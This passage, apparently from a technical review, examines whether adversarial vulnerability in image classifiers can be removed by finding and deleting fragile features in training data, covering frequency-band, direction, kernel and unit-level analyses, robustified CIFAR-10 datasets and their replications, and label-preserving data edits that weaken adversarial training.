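SAM therefore repaired a fault in the model but did not change its reliance on fragile patterns. The repair raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1% against very small perturbations. It made no difference once perturbations reached 5/255, because three brightness steps were already enough to change the features that both networks had learned from the data.

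## How can the fragile features in a data set be found?

The relabelling experiments show that ordinary photographs contain fragile patterns, but they don't identify any specific one. To delete a pattern from a data set, a program needs a description of it. The coarsest description researchers have tried is a band of frequencies in the image. Researchers have also described fragile features as directions in the space of all images, functions computed from the training data, or single units inside a network. A coarse description is easy to use, but deleting everything it covers also removes robust patterns. A finer description is more exact but depends more on the network used to find it.

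### Frequency bands

A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves make up broad areas of light and colour, and high-frequency waves make up detail that changes from one pixel to the next. A low-pass filter removes the high frequencies, and a high-pass filter removes the low ones. People barely notice the highest frequencies, so many researchers suspected that fragile patterns lie there.

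In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained a ResNet-18 on filtered CIFAR-10 images and tested it on unfiltered ones. They arranged the waves that make up each image on a grid, with the lowest frequency at the centre, and drew a circle of radius r around that point. One training set kept only the low-frequency waves inside the circle, and the other kept only the high-frequency waves outside it.

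| Radius r | Test accuracy, trained on low frequencies | Test accuracy, trained on high frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.67% | 20.02% |
| 8 | 71.54% | 9.20% |
| 12 | 75.16% | 9.97% |
| 16 | 77.14% | 12.81% |

Their standard network scored 85.6%, and guessing would score 10%. The low scores in the right-hand column could be due entirely to a mismatch between the training and test images. Those networks had fitted over 93% of their own training images, but the test images were full of low frequencies that the training images lacked. The scores therefore don't show that high frequencies are almost useless.

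In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin, Lopes and colleagues avoided the mismatch by filtering the training and test images in the same way. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 reached over 50% accuracy with high-pass images in which a person sees almost nothing, and over 30% with low-pass images that look like blobs of colour. So both high and low frequencies help to predict the class. Networks trained on whole images also use the high frequencies. Wang and colleagues show CIFAR-10 images for which such a network correctly classifies the high-frequency part but misclassifies the low-frequency part, which looks almost the same as the original to a person.

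A frequency band can be useful without being fragile. To measure fragility, Yin and colleagues added a single wave of fixed size to the test images, recorded the error rate, and repeated this for every frequency. On CIFAR-10, a standard network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Filtering out high frequencies would therefore not necessarily stop an attacker, who could use other frequencies instead, even though PGD perturbations made for this network contained more high frequencies than natural images do. For this reason, Yin and colleagues did not expect JPEG compression, which several groups had proposed as a defence because it discards fine detail, to withstand a worst-case attack.

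The fragile band also differs between data sets. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, restricted PGD to chosen frequencies. If D is the transform from pixels to frequencies and M is a mask that equals 1 at the chosen frequencies and 0 elsewhere, each ℓ2 step follows the direction

$$D^{-1}\left(M \odot D(\nabla_x L)\right).$$

The ℓ∞ version also replaces each value by its sign, which puts some of the perturbation into other frequencies, so its bands are only approximately separate. High-frequency attacks were the most effective against standard CIFAR-10 networks. ImageNet and Tiny-ImageNet networks were most sensitive to low and middle frequencies, even without adversarial training.

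Maiya and colleagues also deleted frequencies at random during training and then tested on whole images. Deleting 90% of the lowest 16 of the 64 frequencies reduced accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on Tiny-ImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. They found similar differences between the data sets with another network design and after shrinking the larger images, so image size doesn't seem to be the cause. Someone who concluded from CIFAR-10 that high frequencies should be deleted would therefore delete the wrong band from ImageNet.

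Maiya and colleagues attribute the differences to the data set alone, but later work contradicts this. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that the sensitive frequencies also depend on the training method and the architecture. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that perturbations made for a network that relied more on low frequencies were more concentrated in those frequencies than perturbations made for a standard network. A frequency analysis of one network therefore reflects both the data and that network.

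### Directions in the space of images

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so it is a point in 3,072-dimensional space. A linear feature measures how far the point lies along one direction. Goh looked for useful but fragile directions in the CIFAR-10 images of trucks and frogs. He started with the singular vectors of the images, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. In his formula for robust usefulness, an ℓ2 attacker with budget ε can move the feature along such a direction by ε/λ standard deviations, where λ is the standard deviation of the images along that direction. Directions with little variation are therefore fragile.

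In this data set, the directions with little variation corresponded to high frequencies and were poor predictors of the class. No single direction was both fragile and clearly useful. Goh obtained a feature that was both by adding up all the directions below a robustness threshold, each given the sign of its correlation with the label.

For example, suppose that sixteen uncorrelated directions each have standard deviation λ and a correlation of 0.2 with the label. Their sum has a correlation of 0.2 × √16 = 0.8 with the label. Its standard deviation is four times as large as that of each direction, but an attacker can also move it four times as far, so the attacker can still shift it by ε/λ standard deviations. The sum is therefore four times as useful as each direction and exactly as fragile. A search that scored the directions one at a time would reject all sixteen as nearly useless, even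 though a classifier could use them together.

Deep networks are not linear, so for them a direction has no fixed weight to read off. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, instead measured how far an image can move in a given set of directions before a trained network F changes its answer. The smallest change within a set of directions S that does this is

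$$\delta_S(x) = \arg\min_{\delta \in S} \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad F(x+\delta) \ne F(x),$$

and its length is the margin of x in S. A small margin suggests that the network relies on something in those directions and that a small change can overturn it. They estimated margins with DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues first measured margins on artificial data with 100 dimensions, where one direction separated the classes and the other 99 contained only noise. The median margin of a trained network was 2.5 along the informative direction and 12.4 when the search used all the others. In three randomly chosen directions it was 27.9, because random directions overlap only slightly with the informative one. A margin measurement therefore finds a fragile feature only if the researcher already has a good idea of where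 to look. For photographs, they used waves of different frequencies as directions and found clear differences in margin, which disappeared with random directions.

To test whether small margins come from the network's design rather than the data, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped the low and high frequencies in every image of MNIST and ImageNet and trained new networks on the swapped images. Networks trained on the original images had small margins at low frequencies and large ones at high frequencies. With the swapped images, the pattern reversed, though not exactly.

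They then deleted features by keeping only the lowest-frequency quarter of the waves in each CIFAR-10 training image, and trained a DenseNet-121, another common image network, on the result. The new network became almost insensitive to changes in the deleted frequencies. It scored 89.67% on the unfiltered test images, about 3 points less than a network trained on the originals. The network trained on the originals scored only 27.45% on filtered images, so it had depended heavily on frequencies that the new network barely needed. These two experiments are the best evidence in this group of studies that deleting a pattern from the training images also ends a network's reliance on it. However, the filter left the low frequencies untouched, so any fragile patterns there stayed in the data.

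A large margin doesn't prove that a direction contains no useful pattern. In another artificial data set, a simple linear rule along one direction separated the classes perfectly, and so did a more complicated rule along another, based on stripes of size 20. When the gap along the simple direction was smaller than 0.2, the trained network almost ignored that direction and used the stripes. Above 0.5, it abruptly switched to using only the simple direction. Similarly, after someone cleans a data set by removing the pattern a network uses, the next network may use another pattern that the first had ignored and that no measurement on the first would have found. Anyone relying on margins would have to measure them again after each round of cleaning.

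Adversarial training can also increase margins most in directions that the perturbations barely use. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that during adversarial training on CIFAR-10, nearly all the perturbations' energy was in the low frequencies, but the margins grew most in the high frequencies. The directions an attack uses are therefore a poor guide to which features a robust network will stop using.

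### Functions computed from the training data

Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, split a network's answer into separate features that add up exactly to that answer. Their method uses a kernel, a rule that scores how similar two inputs are. A kernel machine classifies a new image by comparing it with all the training images and combining their labels according to the scores.

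The neural tangent kernel takes its scores from a neural network f with weights w:

$$\Theta(x, x') = \nabla_w f(x)^\top \nabla_w f(x').$$

A pair of images has a high score if a training step that raises the network's output on one also raises it on the other. If the network is infinitely wide and trained in very small steps, these scores stay constant during training and the finished network is exactly a kernel machine, so its outputs can be calculated without training it.

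The scores for all pairs of n training images $\mathcal{X}$ form a table with n rows and n columns. Each eigenvector $v_i$ of this table gives every training image a number, so it describes one pattern of similarity across the data set, and its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ measures the strength of the pattern. With $\mathcal{Y}$ for the labels, each eigenvector yields a function

$$f^{(i)}(x) = \lambda_i^{-1}\,\Theta(x, \mathcal{X})^\top v_i v_i^\top \mathcal{Y},$$

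which can be applied to any image. Added together, these functions give the network's answer.

The two-feature example shows what the split can uncover. For a linear classifier, the kernel is the ordinary product of the two inputs, $x^\top x'$. The classifier that fits the data is $10x_2$, and it splits into two functions, with rounded weights:

$$10x_2 = (0.80x_1 + 0.06x_2) + (-0.80x_1 + 9.94x_2).$$

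The first function has the larger eigenvalue and is right 90% of the time, with or without an attack. The second is right 100% of the time on clean data and 0% of the time under attack. The split therefore recovers a robust feature from a classifier that gives $x_1$ no weight, and keeping only the first function gives the best robust accuracy possible for this data.

Tsilivis and Kempe applied the method to 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of cars and aeroplanes. They measured each function's accuracy on held-out images, both unaltered and after a one-step gradient attack on that function. The functions with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust. Among the top five, one seemed to follow the image's dominant colour and another its horizontal edges. Many of the top hundred predicted the class but failed under attack, and these looked random to a person. Training fits the patterns with large eigenvalues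 first, so a network of this kind learns its robust features early and most of its fragile ones later.

To check that the kernel describes real networks, they trained two-layer networks, 1,000 or 10,000 units wide. Attacks calculated from the kernel alone lowered these networks' accuracy about as much as attacks calculated from the networks themselves, and eventually to 0%. But they had set up these networks to stay close to the theory. The kernel changes a great deal when networks are trained normally, so a list of features made from the fixed kernel describes an idealised network.

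Keeping only the robust functions works perfectly in the two-feature example, but it failed on images. Tsilivis and Kempe could not get useful accuracy this way without losing robustness, which they take as a further argument for adversarial training. They also tracked the kernel of an ordinary deep network during adversarial training. The kernel changed more than under standard training, and its twenty strongest patterns gained weight relative to the rest. An adversarially trained network therefore seems to learn new robust features as well as rely more on those a standard network has. This is evidence against selecting from a fixed list of features. It is weaker evidence against cleaning the data, because a network retrained on cleaned images can also learn new features.

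### Units inside a network

The finest-grained way to describe a fragile feature is as a single unit of a network's representation. In *Distilling Robust and Non-Robust Features in Adversarial Examples by Information Bottleneck*, Kim, Lee and Ro (2022) sorted units into robust and non-robust ones. They used an information bottleneck, which limits how much information about the input a representation can contain while keeping what the prediction needs. Adding noise is one way to impose this limit. Kim and colleagues injected noise into each unit, evaluated how information then flowed through the representation, and divided the units by the size of the noise.

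They report that the separated features correlate strongly with the class the network assigns to an adversarial example, and that people can recognise meaningful content in them. They also built an attack that amplifies the gradient of the non-robust units, and it broke the models' robustness. This supports their way of sorting the units if the attack does better than one that treats all units alike.

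The noise test, however, measures how much the prediction depends on a unit's exact value. A feature's fragility depends on how far a small change to the image can move that value, which the test doesn't measure by itself. The noise is also random, while an attacker picks the worst change available.

The method also has to put each unit entirely in one group, even if the unit is a mixture of the kind Goh described. Such mixing might explain why Kim and colleagues found recognisable content in their features, while the fragile functions of Tsilivis and Kempe looked random. A unit also exists in only one network, so somebody cleaning a data set would still have to work out which pattern in the images the unit responds to.

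### Why no list of fragile features is complete

All of these methods use some model to find features, even if it is only a linear one. Nakkiran argues that the definition of a fragile feature makes this unavoidable, because for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the data.

A fragile feature is easy to construct in the two-feature example. Input $x_1$ is always +1 or −1. Define a new feature that equals $x_1$ at these two values and $-x_1$ everywhere else. The new feature is identical to $x_1$ on the data, so it is equally useful, but an attacker can reverse its sign by changing the input from 1 to 0.99. The same construction works on images whenever each real image has a close neighbour that could never occur naturally. By the definition of Ilyas and colleagues, such a data set always contains fragile features, and cleaning cannot remove them all. Nakkiran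 calls the definition vacuous for this reason.

A linear classifier cannot learn the new feature, though, and while a large network could, there is no obvious reason why it would. Asking whether a data set contains a fragile feature is therefore useful only for a given class of models trained in a given way.

Tsilivis and Kempe found that the leading features were much the same across seven kernels from different architectures. In practice, a list of fragile features made with several standard networks should therefore cover much of what another standard network would learn. Experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that it may miss features a network trained without labels would learn.

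A list of fragile features can also include some that aren't in the data. Nakkiran's black and white squares contain no fragile pattern, and a simple linear classifier can withstand ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.9 on them, but changes of 0.01 fooled the ResNet-18 he trained. Measuring that network's margins would turn up small margins that correspond to nothing in the data. Comparing separately trained networks, as the Jensen-Shannon score does, can expose such faults.

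Whether a feature is fragile also depends on the kind of change made to the image. Yin and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks on images with artificial fog, which mainly alters low frequencies. A standard network's accuracy fell from 96.3% on clean images to 90.0% in fog, and an adversarially trained network's fell from 87.3% to 72.6%. The features that withstood small pixel changes were less reliable in fog. Removing every feature that is fragile under an ℓ∞ attack could therefore leave a network more dependent on patterns that fog destroys.

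Rewriting every training image through an adversarially trained network keeps whatever features that network's representation captures, so it doesn't require a list of fragile features. The result still depends on the model, because a different robust network, or one trained with a different perturbation budget, would keep different features.

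## Does retraining on a cleaned data set make a model robust?

Retraining on cleaned data can make an image classifier more robust, mainly against very small perturbations. In the best-known experiment, a network trained normally on modified CIFAR-10 images kept about 48% accuracy under attack, compared with 4.49% for a standard network and 82.48% for an adversarially trained one. Later researchers found that most of the gain disappears under larger perturbations or stronger attacks.

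### Rewriting images through a robust network

Ilyas and colleagues wanted a training set in which only robust features predict the label. Let C be an adversarially trained network and $F_C$ the features in its representation. The new data $\hat{\mathcal{D}}_R$ should satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat{\mathcal{D}}_R}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] = \begin{cases} \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] & \text{if } f \in F_C,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

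Every feature that the robust network uses stays as useful as it was, and all other features become useless. Since nobody can list the other features, they approximated this condition for CIFAR-10 as follows:

1. Train a ResNet-50 adversarially on the original images, here with seven-step PGD at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.
2. For each training image x with label y, draw another training image x′ at random, whatever its class.
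3. Starting from x′, change the pixel values by gradient descent until the robust network's representation g of the changed image is as close as possible to its representation of x:

$$x_r = \arg\min_{z \in [0,1]^d} \|g(z) - g(x)\|_2.$$

4. Store the result with the label y.
5. Train a new network on the stored images in the standard way, and test it on the original test images.

Step 3 took 1,000 gradient steps per image. It doesn't limit the size of the perturbation, so the image can change completely. The result looks related to the class of x to a person.

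The search starts from a random image x′ so that the features it leaves unchanged are useless for predicting the label y. Those features come from x′, whose class is unrelated to y. If x′ contains a faint texture typical of trucks, that texture appears about equally often under all ten labels, so the new network learns nothing from it. This works only if the search changes just the features it is meant to change, which Ilyas and colleagues had to assume.

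In the two-feature example, the robust classifier uses only $x_1$. Each rewritten case therefore combines $x_1$ from one case with $x_2$ from another, so $x_2$ is no longer related to the label. A new classifier trained on these cases relies on $x_1$ and reaches 90% accuracy with or without an attack, which is the best possible result.

### Results at small budgets

Real images gave a weaker result. Ilyas and colleagues also built a control set by running the same procedure with a standard network instead of the robust one. They made a second version of each set by starting from random noise rather than another photograph.

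| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, standard training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Robustified set, from images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Robustified set, from noise | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |
| Control set, from images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
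| Control set, from noise | 45.60% | 1.50% | 0.0% |

Networks trained on the control set had almost no robust accuracy, so rewriting images does not by itself make a network robust. The gain must come from the features of the robust network. Ilyas and colleagues found the same pattern when the new network had a different design from the one used for rewriting, which makes it unlikely that the images simply encode the old network's weights.

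However, the robustified set is a worse defence than adversarial training in every column. It lowers clean accuracy by about 10 points instead of 4.4, and its robust accuracy is 34 points below that of adversarial training at a budget of 0.25 and 49 points below at 0.5.

To find out where the robustness is lost, Ilyas and colleagues attacked a network trained on the robustified set on three kinds of image, with a budget of 0.25. It kept 77.33% accuracy on the rewritten images it had trained on, 62.49% on rewritten versions of the test images, and 48.27% on the ordinary test images. About half of the drop comes from ordinary overfitting and the other half from the difference between rewritten and ordinary images. Better generalisation alone would not have closed the gap with the adversarially trained network, which kept higher accuracy on new images than this network did on images it had already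 seen.

To check whether the attack was too weak, they also ran PGD for up to 2,500 steps with various step sizes, and repeated it with the Carlini–Wagner loss, which compares the network's raw score for the true class with its highest score for any other class. Accuracy changed by at most 2 points and levelled off at 48.27% with both losses.

### Larger budgets

Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with a ResNet-50 that they had adversarially trained at ℓ∞ 8/255. They attacked each network with 100 steps of PGD towards a chosen wrong class.

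| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ 3/255 | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% | 14.2% |
| Robustified set | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| Control set | 81.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

At 8/255, the budget most researchers use for CIFAR-10, the robustified set was no better than the control. This looks like a failed replication, but the two groups tested attacks of different strength. If an attacker changes each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by ε, the ℓ2 length of the change is

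$$\|\delta\|_2 = \varepsilon\sqrt{3072} \approx 55.4\,\varepsilon.$$

An ℓ∞ budget of 3/255 thus allows ℓ2 changes of up to about 0.65, and 8/255 allows up to about 1.74. The smallest attack in the replication could change an image more than the largest attack in the original experiment, and the attack at 8/255 could change it more than three times as much. The two results are therefore compatible. In both experiments, the new network resists small changes but loses its advantage as they grow. At 5/255 in the replication, its accuracy had already fallen to 9.3%, while the adversarially trained network's was still 78.8%.

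Accuracy declined more slowly on SVHN, a data set of house numbers. A network trained on the robustified set reached 66.3% at a perturbation size of 3/255, 37.5% at 5/255 and 12.7% at 8/255. A standard network also did better on these digits, with 47.7%, 17.5% and 4.0% at the same sizes, so part of the difference comes from the task. Adversarial training gave 82.1% at 5/255 and 63.2% at 8/255.

All of these figures, including those for adversarial training, are probably somewhat too high, because an attack aimed at a single wrong class is harder than one that can end in any wrong class.

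An earlier replication points to the same decline. In *Not So Robust After All*, Garaev, Rasheed and Khan (2023) used a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with ℓ2 attacks to build a robustified set, starting from noise. Under PGD, a network trained on this set had 48.3% accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.25 and 20.2% at 0.5, very close to the original figures, while the adversarially trained network had 82% and 75%. Five steps of PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.025, or about six brightness levels, reduced the new network's accuracy to 16.8% and the adversarially trained network's to 54%.

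Garaev and colleagues conclude that ℓ∞ attacks are more dangerous than ℓ2 attacks and that researchers had underestimated them. The size of the allowed changes is a simpler explanation, since an ℓ∞ budget of 0.025 allows ℓ2 changes of up to 1.39. A mismatch between the training and attack norms can't be the main cause. When they built the cleaned set from a network trained with ℓ∞ attacks, a network retrained on that set scored 15.5% under the same ℓ∞ attack, compared with 68.3% for the original network.

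### Stronger attacks

A gain in robustness at small budgets could still come from gradients that don't help the attack. Tsilivis and colleagues tested this by training four kinds of network on the robustified data set that Ilyas and colleagues had published. They attacked the networks with PGD and AutoAttack at ℓ2 budgets of 64/255 (about 0.25) and 128/255 (about 0.5), almost exactly the original budgets.

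| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD, ℓ2 0.5 | AutoAttack, ℓ2 0.25 | AutoAttack, ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 65.25% | 63.73% | 10.42% | 0.47% |
| AlexNet | 57.07% | 26.58% | 8.11% | 0.62% |
| VGG11 | 68.41% | 47.49% | 26.33% | 6.94% |
| ResNet20 | 72.36% | 35.71% | 7.21% | 0.19% |

PGD lowered the small network's accuracy by only 1.5 points, while AutoAttack at the same budget lowered it to less than 1%. The network's overconfidence had again made the gradients vanish. Training on a second robustified set, made from a network trained with ℓ∞ attacks, gave accuracies between 7% and 53% under PGD at 8/255 and at most 0.40% under AutoAttack.

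These results may not fully apply to the ResNet-50 in the original experiment. Tsilivis and colleagues trained their networks for up to 2,000 passes through the data and chose the learning rate that gave the highest robust accuracy under gradient-based attacks. Choosing the rate this way favours networks whose gradients are useless to an attacker. The original ResNet-50 also kept its accuracy under attacks using the Carlini–Wagner loss, which should expose a network that only appears robust because it is overconfident.

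The other evidence on this point is mixed. With the set built from an ℓ2-trained network, Garaev and colleagues found that ten steps of a Carlini–Wagner attack left a ResNet-50 with 21.9% accuracy at a stated budget of 0.25, less than half of what PGD left. With the set built from an ℓ∞-trained network, the Carlini–Wagner attack was weaker than PGD, leaving 51.0% accuracy compared with 41.4%. Crawford and colleagues used an attack aimed at a chosen class, which overconfidence doesn't stall. When a network is very confident in one class, its loss for any other class is large, and so is the gradient of that loss with respect to the network's scores. Their ResNet-50 still kept 42.2% accuracy at 3/255.

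Some of the gain against very small perturbations is therefore probably real. The obvious way to measure how much of it is real would be to run AutoAttack on a ResNet-50 trained on the robustified set, but none of these groups did.

### Why the fragile features return

Li and colleagues compared fragile and robust features across different ways of learning. Training on the robustified set gave less robustness than adversarial training, and they took this as a sign that robust features are not enough to make a model robust. A model trained on robust features could still have some other weakness. Adversarial bugs are the obvious candidate, because adversarial training protects against them and changing the data might not.

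Crawford and colleagues checked this with their Jensen-Shannon score, which is low when an attack hardly affects other networks trained in the same way. At 8/255, only 9.6% of the successful attacks on the network trained on the robustified set scored below 0.10. Even if all of these had failed, robust accuracy would have risen only from 2.0% to about 11%, far below the 61.6% reached by adversarial training. Most of the attacks altered features that the other networks had also learned, so the network must have learned fragile features from data that were supposed to contain none.

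To see what the new network had learned, they ran the rewriting procedure again with it in place of the adversarially trained network, producing a second-order robust data set. If the new network used the same robust features as the adversarially trained one, the images should again look like the class of their label. Instead, they mostly looked like the unrelated photographs they had started from, as images rewritten through a standard network do. The same happened on SVHN.

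Crawford and colleagues make the comparison by looking at sample images, and they report no accuracy for a network trained on the second-order set. The scores suggest a less complete relapse. At 5/255, 30.9% of successful attacks on the new network scored below 0.10, compared with 14.5% for a standard network and 42.8% for an adversarially trained one. At this budget, features were harder to alter in the new network than in a standard one, but much easier than in the network used to make its training data.

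Crawford and colleagues attribute the return of fragile features to entanglement. They cite Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) and Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022) as evidence that the features of adversarially trained networks overlap heavily with those of standard networks, and that a robust feature can be made up of many useful fragile ones. If so, an image that reproduces the robust feature also contains the fragile ones, and a new network can learn them separately.

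A variation on the two-feature example shows how this could happen. Suppose a network's representation is the single number $x_1 + x_2$. Its sign matches the label 90% of the time, and an attacker who can move each input by 0.2 can't change the sign, so a classifier that uses only the sign is as robust as possible. The exact value also shows whether $x_1$ agrees with the label, because it is 1.1 or −1.1 when they agree and 0.9 or −0.9 when they don't.

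Rewritten data that match these values exactly also preserve this difference. A flexible new network can learn that 1.1 means +1 and 0.9 means −1, and so classify all clean data correctly. But an attacker only has to change 1.1 to 0.9, or the reverse, so robust accuracy is 0%. In this small example, adversarial training would avoid the problem by using $x_1$ alone. A deep network may have no activation as robust as $x_1$.

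This is a good reply to Li and colleagues, because the robustified set can't show that robust features are insufficient if networks trained on it go back to using fragile ones. But it also weakens the case for cleaning, because it means that a data set does not determine which features a network will learn from it. Adversarial training penalises a fragile feature as soon as the network starts to rely on it, but a data set cleaned in advance provides no such correction.

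### The need for a robust network first

The procedure is also partly circular, because it requires an adversarially trained network. The network it produces is less accurate than that one, both on clean images and under attack, so someone who wants a robust classifier could use the adversarially trained network from step 1.

Cleaning a data set also doesn't save computation for the person who does it. With seven attack steps and one update, adversarial training needs about eight passes through the network per image in each epoch (one round through the data). Rewriting each image in 1,000 steps takes about as much computation as 125 more epochs of adversarial training. Starting from noise took 10,000 steps, which is ten times as much. The extra computation could be worthwhile only if many other people trained their own networks on the finished images, but Tsilivis and colleagues tried four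 network designs, and none withstood AutoAttack at the usual budgets.

The experiment was originally meant to test where adversarial examples come from, and none of this counts against it as such a test. It uses the robust network as a measuring instrument, and the contrast with the control set shows that changing only the data can change how robust a network is.

Adversarial training, the standard for comparison, gives accuracy well above zero even under AutoAttack. In *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 that had 82.17% clean accuracy and 46.99% under AutoAttack at ℓ∞ 8/255. A larger network, WideResNet-28-10, had 85.81% clean accuracy and 53.91% under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 50.63% for the ResNet-18 under the same attack. The top network on RobustBench is larger still, so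 the gap in robustness between training on cleaned data and the best adversarial training is likely larger than these figures suggest.

### Optimising the images directly

Tsilivis and colleagues needed no robust network, because they optimised the training images directly. This normally means training a new network after every small change to the images. They avoided that with the neural tangent kernel, for which a single formula gives the finished classifier:

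$$\hat f(x) = K(x, \mathcal{X})^\top K(\mathcal{X}, \mathcal{X})^{-1} \mathcal{Y}.$$

K contains the kernel's similarity scores. Because the formula contains the training images $\mathcal{X}$ and their labels $\mathcal{Y}$, a program can calculate how a small change to any of them would affect the finished classifier. Their method, adv-KIP, works like this:

1. Take a sample of the training data as the set to be optimised.
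2. Draw a separate batch of training data to stand in for test images.
3. Attack this batch with PGD, using the classifier that the formula gives for the current set.
4. Change the images and labels in the set slightly, in the direction that most reduces the classifier's loss on the attacked batch.
5. Repeat from step 2 until robust accuracy on held-out images stops rising.

The method seemed to work for kernel classifiers. On MNIST, training on only 5,000 optimised images gave 96.31% accuracy on clean images and 76.62% under a PGD attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, training on 40,000 optimised images gave 60.14% accuracy on clean images and 36.30% under PGD with a budget of 8/255.

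Compressing the data did not produce these gains. The method builds on Kernel Inducing Points, an earlier method for data set distillation, which shrinks a data set while preserving clean accuracy. Tsilivis and colleagues found that models trained on sets made with the earlier method had almost no robustness. With 5,000 MNIST images, for example, clean accuracy was 97.51%, and a one-step attack reduced accuracy to zero. A data set reduced to what a classifier needs for clean accuracy evidently still contains the fragile patterns.

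However, ordinary networks trained on the adv-KIP images failed under AutoAttack. The PGD results were even more misleading on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. A small convolutional network trained on the MNIST images had about 97% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD, slightly more than the 95.82% of an adversarially trained network. AutoAttack reduced the convolutional network's accuracy to 0.00%, while the adversarially trained network kept 88.77%.

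The cause is step 3, where the optimisation lowers the loss under PGD. It can do that either by making the classifier robust or by making its gradients useless to PGD. Tsilivis and colleagues found that the kernel classifier's gradients shrank steadily as the images changed. In the networks trained on the finished images, the loss fell towards zero on correctly classified test images but kept rising on misclassified ones. During adversarial training, the loss fell on both.

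They tried to repair the method by giving the attack in step 3 a loss that does not depend on how large the network's scores are, and separately by changing the objective to balance clean and robust accuracy. Neither change made much difference. Adversarial training also uses PGD in its inner loop but doesn't fail in this way. They leave open why optimising the weights against this attack leads to real robustness, while optimising the data against it leads to false robustness.

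### Strengthening fragile features instead

Small edits to training images can also make a model less robust, and they are more effective at this than at making it robust. Tao and colleagues studied an attacker who changes each training image by at most 8/255, leaves the labels correct, and wants adversarial training on these images to produce a fragile network. This attack, which they called a stability attack, strengthens the patterns that already indicate the right class, so the images become easier to classify.

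In the two-feature example, an adversarially trained classifier ignores $x_2 = 0.1y$ because an attack of size 0.2 reverses its sign. Suppose someone adds 0.2y to $x_2$ in all the training data, making it 0.3y. The attack used in training can reduce this only to 0.1y, so $x_2$ predicts the label perfectly even under attack, and the classifier relies on it completely. In the unedited test data, $x_2$ is still 0.1y, so the same attack reverses its sign and robust accuracy is 0%.

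Tao and colleagues proved a general version of this for a simple statistical model with one strong, robust input and many weak, fragile ones, whose average value is ηy, where y is the label. If someone shifts every input by ε towards its label, adversarial training with budget ε produces the same fragile classifier as standard training on the original data. The smallest training budget that prevents this is ε + η, which in the example is 0.3 instead of 0.2.

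For any kind of data, a budget of 2ε covers every attack of size up to ε, because an image that an attacker has moved by at most ε from the original is at most 2ε from the edited version.

On photographs, the edit weakens adversarial training but does not defeat it. Tao and colleagues made the edited images by running PGD in reverse, searching for the change that most lowers the loss for the true class. They computed this loss with a network they had briefly adversarially trained at a small budget of 2/255. They then adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on the edited images at 8/255 and measured its accuracy on ordinary test images and its robustness to AutoAttack at 8/255.

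| Data set | Clean accuracy: original → edited | Robust accuracy: original → edited |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.17% → 88.07% | 46.99% → 35.44% |
| SVHN | 93.95% → 96.06% | 50.50% → 35.43% |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.15% → 62.22% | 24.30% → 18.74% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 49.34% → 55.92% | 18.54% → 12.53% |

Clean accuracy rose in all four cases, so someone who tested only on unaltered images would think the data had improved. The loss of robustness also carried over to networks of other designs. Tao and colleagues made the edited images with a ResNet-18, but a WideResNet-28-10's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20 steps of PGD also fell, from 53.91% to 41.07%.

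The effect of the edits depends on the network used to make them. An earlier method, Unlearnable Examples, also lowers the loss on each image but uses a network without adversarial training. It left AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 47.25%, about the same as with unedited data. Adversarial training at 8/255 seems to keep a model from relying on the very fragile patterns that such a network uses, but not on slightly sturdier ones that edits have strengthened.

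A larger perturbation budget in training repairs the damage, as the theory suggests. Training on the edited CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 14/255 instead of 8/255 raised robust accuracy to 48.63%, with clean accuracy at 80.00%. Mixing in unedited images also helps. Accuracy under 20 steps of PGD was 37.61% when all the training images were edited, 46.98% when 40% were unedited, 49.20% when 60% were unedited, and 50.63% when none were edited. An attacker who wants to harm adversarial training this way therefore needs to control most of the data set.

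## Does correcting labels or dropping examples help?

Correcting labels can remove the vulnerability that arises when a network memorises mislabelled training images. In artificial data, such errors can make a classifier fragile even when nothing else in the data would. They probably matter much less in standard photograph collections, where they are few and tend to fall on unusual images. Softer labels raise the best robust accuracy from adversarial training by one or two points, and dropping difficult images sometimes also helps a little.

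### How wrong labels make a network fragile

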